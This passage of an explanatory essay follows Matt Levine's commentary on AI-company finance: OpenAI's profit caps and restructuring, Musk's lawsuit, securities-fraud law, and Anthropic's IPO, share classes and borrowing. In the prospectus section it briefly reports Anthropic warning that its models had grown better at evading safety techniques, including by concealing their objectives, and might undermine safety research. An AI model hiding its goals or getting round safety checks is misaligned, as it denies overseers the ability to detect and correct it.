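If the $157 billion valuation were treated as a forecast of total profit, Microsoft would get 51.8 percent of the stock. Each side had hired an investment bank to argue for a different profit forecast. Morgan Stanley, for Microsoft, would argue that profits would be modest and that Microsoft should get about 75 percent, while Goldman Sachs, for OpenAI, would argue that profits would be enormous and that 10 percent was enough. OpenAI had once advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could say what role money would play after AGI. Levine regretted that, when he worked at Goldman, he had never given a client that reason not to worry about the value of a derivative.

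OpenAI could have become a for-profit company without the exchange and kept the waterfall, but then anyone buying new shares would first have had to work out what Microsoft's strange claim was worth. It was simpler to negotiate that value once, in the exchange.

Levine's shortcut ignores a complication that he partly admitted in a footnote. A valuation is an average over many possible futures, and the waterfall divides profits differently depending on their size. If OpenAI is certain to make $500 billion, then under his assumptions Microsoft gets $137.5 billion and the nonprofit about $234 billion. If it is instead equally likely to make $1 trillion or nothing, the average is still $500 billion, but Microsoft's expected share falls to about $69 billion and the nonprofit's rises to about $367 billion. The nonprofit's claim works much like the call options that Levine used to sell, because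 it pays very little unless profits pass $272 billion and is worth more when the range of outcomes is wider.

### Musk's bid and the end of the caps

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had fallen out with Altman, complicated the plan in February 2025 by leading a $97.4 billion bid to buy control of OpenAI from the nonprofit. In *Sure Elon Musk Might Buy OpenAI*, Levine (2025) recalled Musk's takeover of Twitter, when the board and its bankers had met to discuss only whether he was offering more than the company was otherwise worth. Bret Taylor had chaired Twitter's board and now chaired OpenAI's (Fortune, 2025).

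This time Taylor's board had a legal duty to the mission, so it had to consider what would happen to AGI under Musk as well as the price. Altman tweeted "no thank you" almost at once, which 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* called a probable legal mistake, because the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board, acting at arm's length from the company Altman ran. The bid was awkward for OpenAI even if the board rejected it, because to convert, OpenAI had to pay the nonprofit a fair price for what the nonprofit was giving up. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* noted that press reports had put that payment at between $30 billion and $37.5 billion.

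In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. In *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, published on 6 May, Levine (2025) restated what he called his "dumb simple model" of OpenAI. The complicated part was the investors' claims on the profits, which "until recently" all had caps. The new plan would replace those claims with ordinary stock for everyone. In *OpenAI Can’t Have It Both Ways With the Money*, Levine's Bloomberg colleague Parmy Olson (2025) thought investors might be the most pleased, and noted that the 100-times cap appeared to be gone.

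Altman said the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were many strong competitors. Lovely objected that if OpenAI no longer expected profits in the trillions, profits would never reach the caps and nobody would bother to remove them. Yet investors had reportedly pushed for their removal. Levine's point that new shareholders have to value old claims gives OpenAI a better argument than Altman's, but it justifies simplifying those claims, not giving away the profits above the caps.

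OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public mission against shareholders' returns. Microsoft received 27 percent of the new corporation and access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years.

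In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used Levine's $272 billion figure as an estimate of the old profit caps, though he thought it was too low. He compared it with reports that OpenAI hoped to go public at $1 trillion, and argued that most of the money OpenAI might make would come in scenarios where profits exceeded even that. He concluded that the nonprofit had lost at least $250 billion.

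Levine had written that he had no idea what the cap was and had not offered his figure as an estimate. The result depends heavily on the figure chosen. With a cap of twenty times Microsoft's investment, the nonprofit would have waited until profits reached about $552 billion. OpenAI had also changed the caps before. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reported that the 100-times cap was due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which, if compounded, would double it in about four years. Mowshowitz's dollar figures are therefore much less certain than his general argument, which still holds because almost any plausible cap would have left the nonprofit with most of the profits from an enormous success.

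The outcome can also be checked against Levine's waterfall. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported the stake's value, and $135 billion for 27 percent implies a company worth $500 billion. At that value, his method gives Microsoft 27.5 percent, which is very close, though it may be luck because the cap was invented. It gives the nonprofit about 47 percent, far more than the 26 percent it received. Employees and other investors would have had about 26 percent but ended up with 47, some of which went to people who had paid for their shares with new money since 2024. Microsoft also gained in a way the percentages don't show, because its stake can now grow in value without limit.

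The attorneys general had hired their own financial advisers, who found the deal fair to the nonprofit, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. The attorneys general also won terms on control. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model, and on safety questions the directors may consider only the mission. California must get 21 days' notice of changes that would weaken these arrangements. Mowshowitz was angry about the money but thought these terms were pretty good, though he would have liked the Foundation to have direct power to hire and fire the chief executive. A repeat of the November 2023 firing would now have to go through the company's board, which at first had nearly the same members as the Foundation's. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the control "illusory", because the nonprofit had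 never been seen to impose its values on the business. It did try once, with that firing, and Levine's first column explains fairly well why it has been reluctant to try again.

Musk had meanwhile sued, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business behind his back, with Microsoft's help. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. On the stand he spoke of "stealing a charity" more than a dozen times, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). His lawyers said they would appeal.

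Because the case was decided on a deadline, the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* emphasised. It also did not decide whether 26 percent was a fair price for the nonprofit's old claim. By then, OpenAI was worth $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

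## Securities law, founder control and the financing of AI companies

When OpenAI sells shares to the public, it will have to deal with shareholders' lawyers as well as attorneys general. Those lawyers sue for securities fraud, which means deceiving investors about something material in connection with buying or selling a security. American lawyers use this law against almost any kind of corporate misconduct, not only false accounts. Levine has pointed this out for years, usually with the phrase "everything is securities fraud".

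### How misconduct becomes a fraud on shareholders

Levine explained on Masters in Business how corporate misconduct leads to lawsuits by shareholders. A public company does something bad, such as dumping pollution or using weak passwords that let hackers in, or its chief executive sexually harasses people. The company had earlier said something reassuring on the subject, for instance in a code of ethics. When the misconduct comes out, the share price drops. People who bought shares before the news sue, saying the company deceived them into paying too much. Sometimes the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, sues as well.

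Levine calls shareholders the easiest victims, though they are rarely the people the company hurt most. Employees who were harassed have different stories, the company will insist on arguing each one separately, and their harm is hard to measure in dollars. But if the stock falls by $1 billion, a lawyer can say that shareholders lost $1 billion, bring one class action for all of them, and settle it for ten cents on the dollar.

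Suppose the company has 100 million shares and the price drops from $100 to $90, which accounts for the $1 billion. The settlement is $100 million, or $1 a share before lawyers' fees. In practice fewer people can claim, because anyone who bought before the company made its false statement did not overpay. Those earlier shareholders get nothing, and they own part of the company that is paying. Much of the money therefore moves between groups of shareholders or comes from an insurer, and the harassed employees get none of it. Still, the company pays a lot for misconduct that might otherwise have cost it very little.

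### Google's drone footage

Levine also repeatedly asks whether "some weird wrinkle of the legal and financial system" will save people from artificial intelligence. His examples are insurance requirements, copyright law and the ban on onion futures. In his Bloomberg column of 2 February 2026, *Musk Mars Merger, Maybe*, he connected this question to his theme that everything is securities fraud, and asked whether that might be the wrinkle.

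Levine wrote about a confidential whistleblower complaint that a former Google employee had sent to the SEC and that the Washington Post had seen. It alleged that in 2024 Google helped an Israeli military contractor analyse drone video. Google's published AI principles at the time ruled out using AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google had also included these policies in its federal filings, so according to the complaint it had misled investors. Levine wrote that if securities fraud really does save humanity from evil war robots, he will expect at least a share of the Nobel Peace Prize.

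The prize is a joke, but it has a decent argument behind it. Google had made a promise to the world that nobody in particular could enforce. Once it repeated the promise to investors, a regulator had a reason to check whether it was true. The SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in large cases, so an employee who knows that an AI company is breaking its own safety policy has a financial reason to report it. That incentive is useful because outsiders can see very little of what happens inside these companies.

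This protection is still weak. The offence is the false statement, so Google could have analysed the same footage without any securities problem if it had never published the principle. A company can also withdraw a promise before breaking it, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. The law even gives labs a mild incentive to say nothing, because a detailed safety policy gives plaintiffs more sentences to quote. Vague statements are safer because courts often decide that no sensible investor relies on a general statement about ethics.

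The shareholders' version of the lawsuit also requires a fall in the share price, and investors may welcome news of a military contract. Even if the price falls, a $100 million settlement will not deter a company that expects to earn billions from the project. The settlement would also come after the harm, so it would do little good if the harm were the one in Levine's question.

Class actions of this kind work mainly for shares that trade on a public market. A buyer normally has to show that they relied on the false statement. For widely traded shares, American courts will presume that the price reflected what the company had said, so everyone who paid that price relied on it. One lawsuit can then cover them all. Fraud law also applies to private share sales, but each investor has to prove what the company told them. When Levine wrote the column, OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude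 models, were both private. Anthropic went public that November, five months after Musk's SpaceX, which by then owned the AI company xAI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's offering in the following year.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public writes a prospectus with its bankers and lawyers. *There's No Time to Buy Cursor* (Levine, 2026) lists the standard contents, including a founder's manifesto, a description of the business, several years of audited accounts and risk factors. If the prospectus contains a material falsehood, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them, so the lawyers try to mention everything that could go wrong.

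Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. They ran to 69,800 words, while Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 15,600 in Meta's. Many of the risks were ordinary, such as losing key staff, but Anthropic also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

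Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picked out a more specific warning about the company's dependence on its own models, which do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. If those models misbehave, they could undermine that work or weaken the training of later models. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned might decline. It warned that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident. Insurance, the first wrinkle on Levine's list, does not look very promising if no one can provide that cover.

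These warnings make Anthropic harder to sue. An investor who loses money because a model escaped the company's control will struggle to claim that the company never warned of the risk. But a warning gives less protection if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility, and courts have let shareholders sue over such warnings. A company therefore has a legal reason to disclose problems it knows about, such as models that hide their objectives. In this case securities law did produce public information about AI safety, although for the benefit of people buying shares.

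That limited purpose bothered several readers. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) objected that nobody had asked the people who bear the risk without owning the shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wanted a second prospectus about the risks to the public. The filing's wording supports them. When Anthropic explained that its models might develop too fast for its safety measures, it listed the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm, which "could adversely affect our business". A risk factor has to end with harm to the business because its purpose is to tell shareholders how their shares might lose value.

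Unlike the journalists who found the warnings wild, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly and had played the danger down quite a lot to look like a normal company. The page counts don't settle this disagreement, because most of those pages are about other things. Anthropic still sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion.

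### Founders who want to keep the vote

Those buyers can sue Anthropic but cannot replace its management. *AI Builds Some Pyramids* (Levine, 2026), published on 16 June, opens with the reasons AI founders resist outside control. One reason is that all technology founders love control. But AI founders also believe they are creating something uniquely powerful and dangerous, and they don't want it to fall into the wrong hands, by which Levine means those of the asset manager BlackRock. He quotes Musk, who did not "feel comfortable building a robot army here" if shareholders could then oust him on the advice of ISS, a firm that recommends how investors should vote.

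Musk was talking about Tesla, where every share has one vote. Founders who plan ahead usually give themselves supervoting shares, which carry extra votes and let them control a company while owning little of it. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53 percent, which is enough to win every ballot. If the founder gives away half of those shares and they become ordinary ones, as they usually do, the founder has 50 of 145 votes, or about 34 percent. A founder with supervoting shares therefore normally has to choose at some point between giving away a fortune and keeping control.

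Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, and they found a way round that choice. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of stock, four of which divide up the power and the money like this:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
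| A | The public, and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |

Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Based on Lichtenberg's figures for the Class N stock, the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company and will own about 2 percent once they have kept their pledges. Their single Class F share will still carry 50.1 percent of the vote, and issuing new stock does not dilute it. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has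 had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days.

Anthropic disclosed all of this, telling investors that Class A holders would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* noted its further warning that directors might be difficult to replace. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way*, complained that the company wanted Wall Street's money without giving investors much say. Many other companies do the same. According to the finance professor Jay Ritter, 41 percent of the companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.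 That should reassure investors somewhat, but it isn't evidence of how founders would handle a dangerous technology.

The trust is supposed to check the founders. Its four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought they looked like a body chosen for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and pointed out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust has not yet had to use its power. OpenAI's nonprofit board also had full control on paper, but that control did not hold when the board used it.

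The motive Levine describes can be an argument for or against founder control. If AI is as dangerous as the founders believe, it matters a great deal who holds the deciding vote, but a founder's wish to hold it is poor evidence that the founder should. A controlling share can let a founder keep an expensive safety measure that impatient shareholders oppose, but it can also let a founder skip one. Musk and Anthropic's co-founders give much the same reason for keeping control, yet people who find it convincing from one often don't from the other.

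### Creating God and asking it for money

Levine's shortest account of an AI lab's business plan is "We will create God and then ask it for money". This barely exaggerates Altman's 2019 statement that OpenAI planned to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn investors a return.

In *The Perfect AI Startup* (Levine, 2025), a 29 September column that began with the startup Thinking Machines, Levine described two sources of value in an AI lab. The first is its product, which loses a lot of money now but might plausibly make "a gajillion dollars" later. The second is its researchers, whom he valued at $10 million or more each, so a lab with a hundred of them has at least $1 billion of talent whether or not it ever builds a godlike AI. But a lab does not own its researchers, so investors can count on that value only while the researchers want to stay. In November 2023,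 Microsoft could have hired nearly everyone at OpenAI without buying the company.

In 2025 Levine wrote that the supply of "science-fiction-suspension-of-disbelief capital" was very large but not in the trillions of dollars. To raise trillions, he argued, AI companies would need boring lenders, who want perhaps 9 percent a year and their money back in five years. He repeated the passage in the February Bloomberg column, which reported that AI companies and projects had borrowed at least $200 billion in 2025.

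A loan pays the same whether the borrower does quite well or takes over the world economy, so a lender, unlike a shareholder, cares only about the chance of not getting paid. Levine used this to explain why Musk might merge his companies, which he had mostly kept apart. xAI was spending around $1 billion a month, and SpaceX was in talks to combine with it. Levine applied a rule from derivatives that a basket of options is worth more than an option on a basket.

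An example with invented numbers illustrates his point. Musk has two companies, each of which owes $100 and is equally likely to end up worth $200 or nothing. If they stay separate, each company's shareholders get $100 half the time, so shareholders get an average of $100 across the two companies, and so do lenders. If they merge, the combined company owes $200. When both halves succeed, it is worth $400 and the shareholders get $200, but that happens only a quarter of the time. When only one succeeds, it is worth $200 and the lenders get all of it.

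| | Shareholders' average payoff | Lenders' average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate companies | $100 | $100 |
| One merged company | $50 | $150 |

The merger creates no value. It moves $50 of expected value from shareholders to lenders, because the successful business now has to pay the failed one's debts. For most of his career Musk raised money from people who wanted risky bets with large potential payoffs, so it made sense to keep the companies separate. If he needs hundreds of billions of dollars from lenders, a large, stable conglomerate may be able to borrow it more cheaply. Levine also gave other reasons for merging, such as that shareholders wouldn't have to worry about Musk's next big idea going to a company they don't own.

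Anthropic's figures broadly fit Levine's claim about trillions. It had raised $141 billion before the IPO, by Mowshowitz's count, and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Blakeley (2026), in *Heads they win. Tails you lose*, added a $26 billion private offering to the $81 billion from the IPO. With the earlier $141 billion, that makes nearly $250 billion from investors prepared to wait, which is less than a third of the commitments. The rest could come from customers as well as lenders, a possibility Levine omits when he contrasts two kinds of investor. Ro (2026), in *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and ‘existential risks to humanity’*, gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. But interest on $1 trillion at 9 percent would be $90 billion a year, so revenue would have to keep growing very fast to support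 borrowing on that scale.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months. Almost all of it came from notes the company had issued that convert into stock, similar to the convertible bonds Levine used to sell. When the stock became more valuable, so did Anthropic's promise to hand it over, and accountants record that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company. Its operating loss was $693 million.

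Borrowing would give lenders power over the founders, even though the Class F share outvotes every other shareholder. A lender does not need a vote, because it can write limits on spending or further borrowing into the loan agreement and demand its money back if the company breaks them.

Levine wrote about the IPO itself in a Money Stuff column titled "How Much Should Anthropic Pop?", which Neely (2026) lists among his sources in *Who gets paid for the IPO gap?*. A pop is the rise in a new stock's price on its first day, and Neely himself thinks it has become harder to justify. Companies traditionally sell shares a little cheaply to reward buyers for taking a risk on an unknown price, but contracts trading on offshore crypto exchanges already implied a price for Anthropic. Its shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, 17 percent above what the initial buyers had paid. On 980 million shares,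 that was a gain of about $13.9 billion, which Anthropic might have raised by charging more. Two days after the listing, Blakeley put the price at around $85, which would have cut the gain to about $2 billion, so the discount may not have been so generous.

An index fund holds the companies in a stock index, mostly in proportion to their size, even if its manager thinks they are overpriced. In *Opting Out of the AI Boom* (Levine, 2026), published on 3 June, Levine expected SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI to go public within months and enter the major indexes by a fast track, so that anyone with an ordinary index fund would own a lot of all three. He asked why nobody offered an index fund without them. The forecast was partly wrong. OpenAI has not listed yet, and his column five days later was titled *No SpaceX in the S&P* (Levine, 2026).

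The 93 pages of warnings are of little use to index investors, because their fund will buy the stock anyway. They also get Class A shares, which carry no real vote. But opting out has a drawback too. Levine began the 8 June column with the view that robots will eventually do all the work, and that the profits now spread among manufacturers, retailers and consultants will go to the AI companies instead. Someone who expects to lose a job that way might want to own some of the stock, even without trusting the people who control it.
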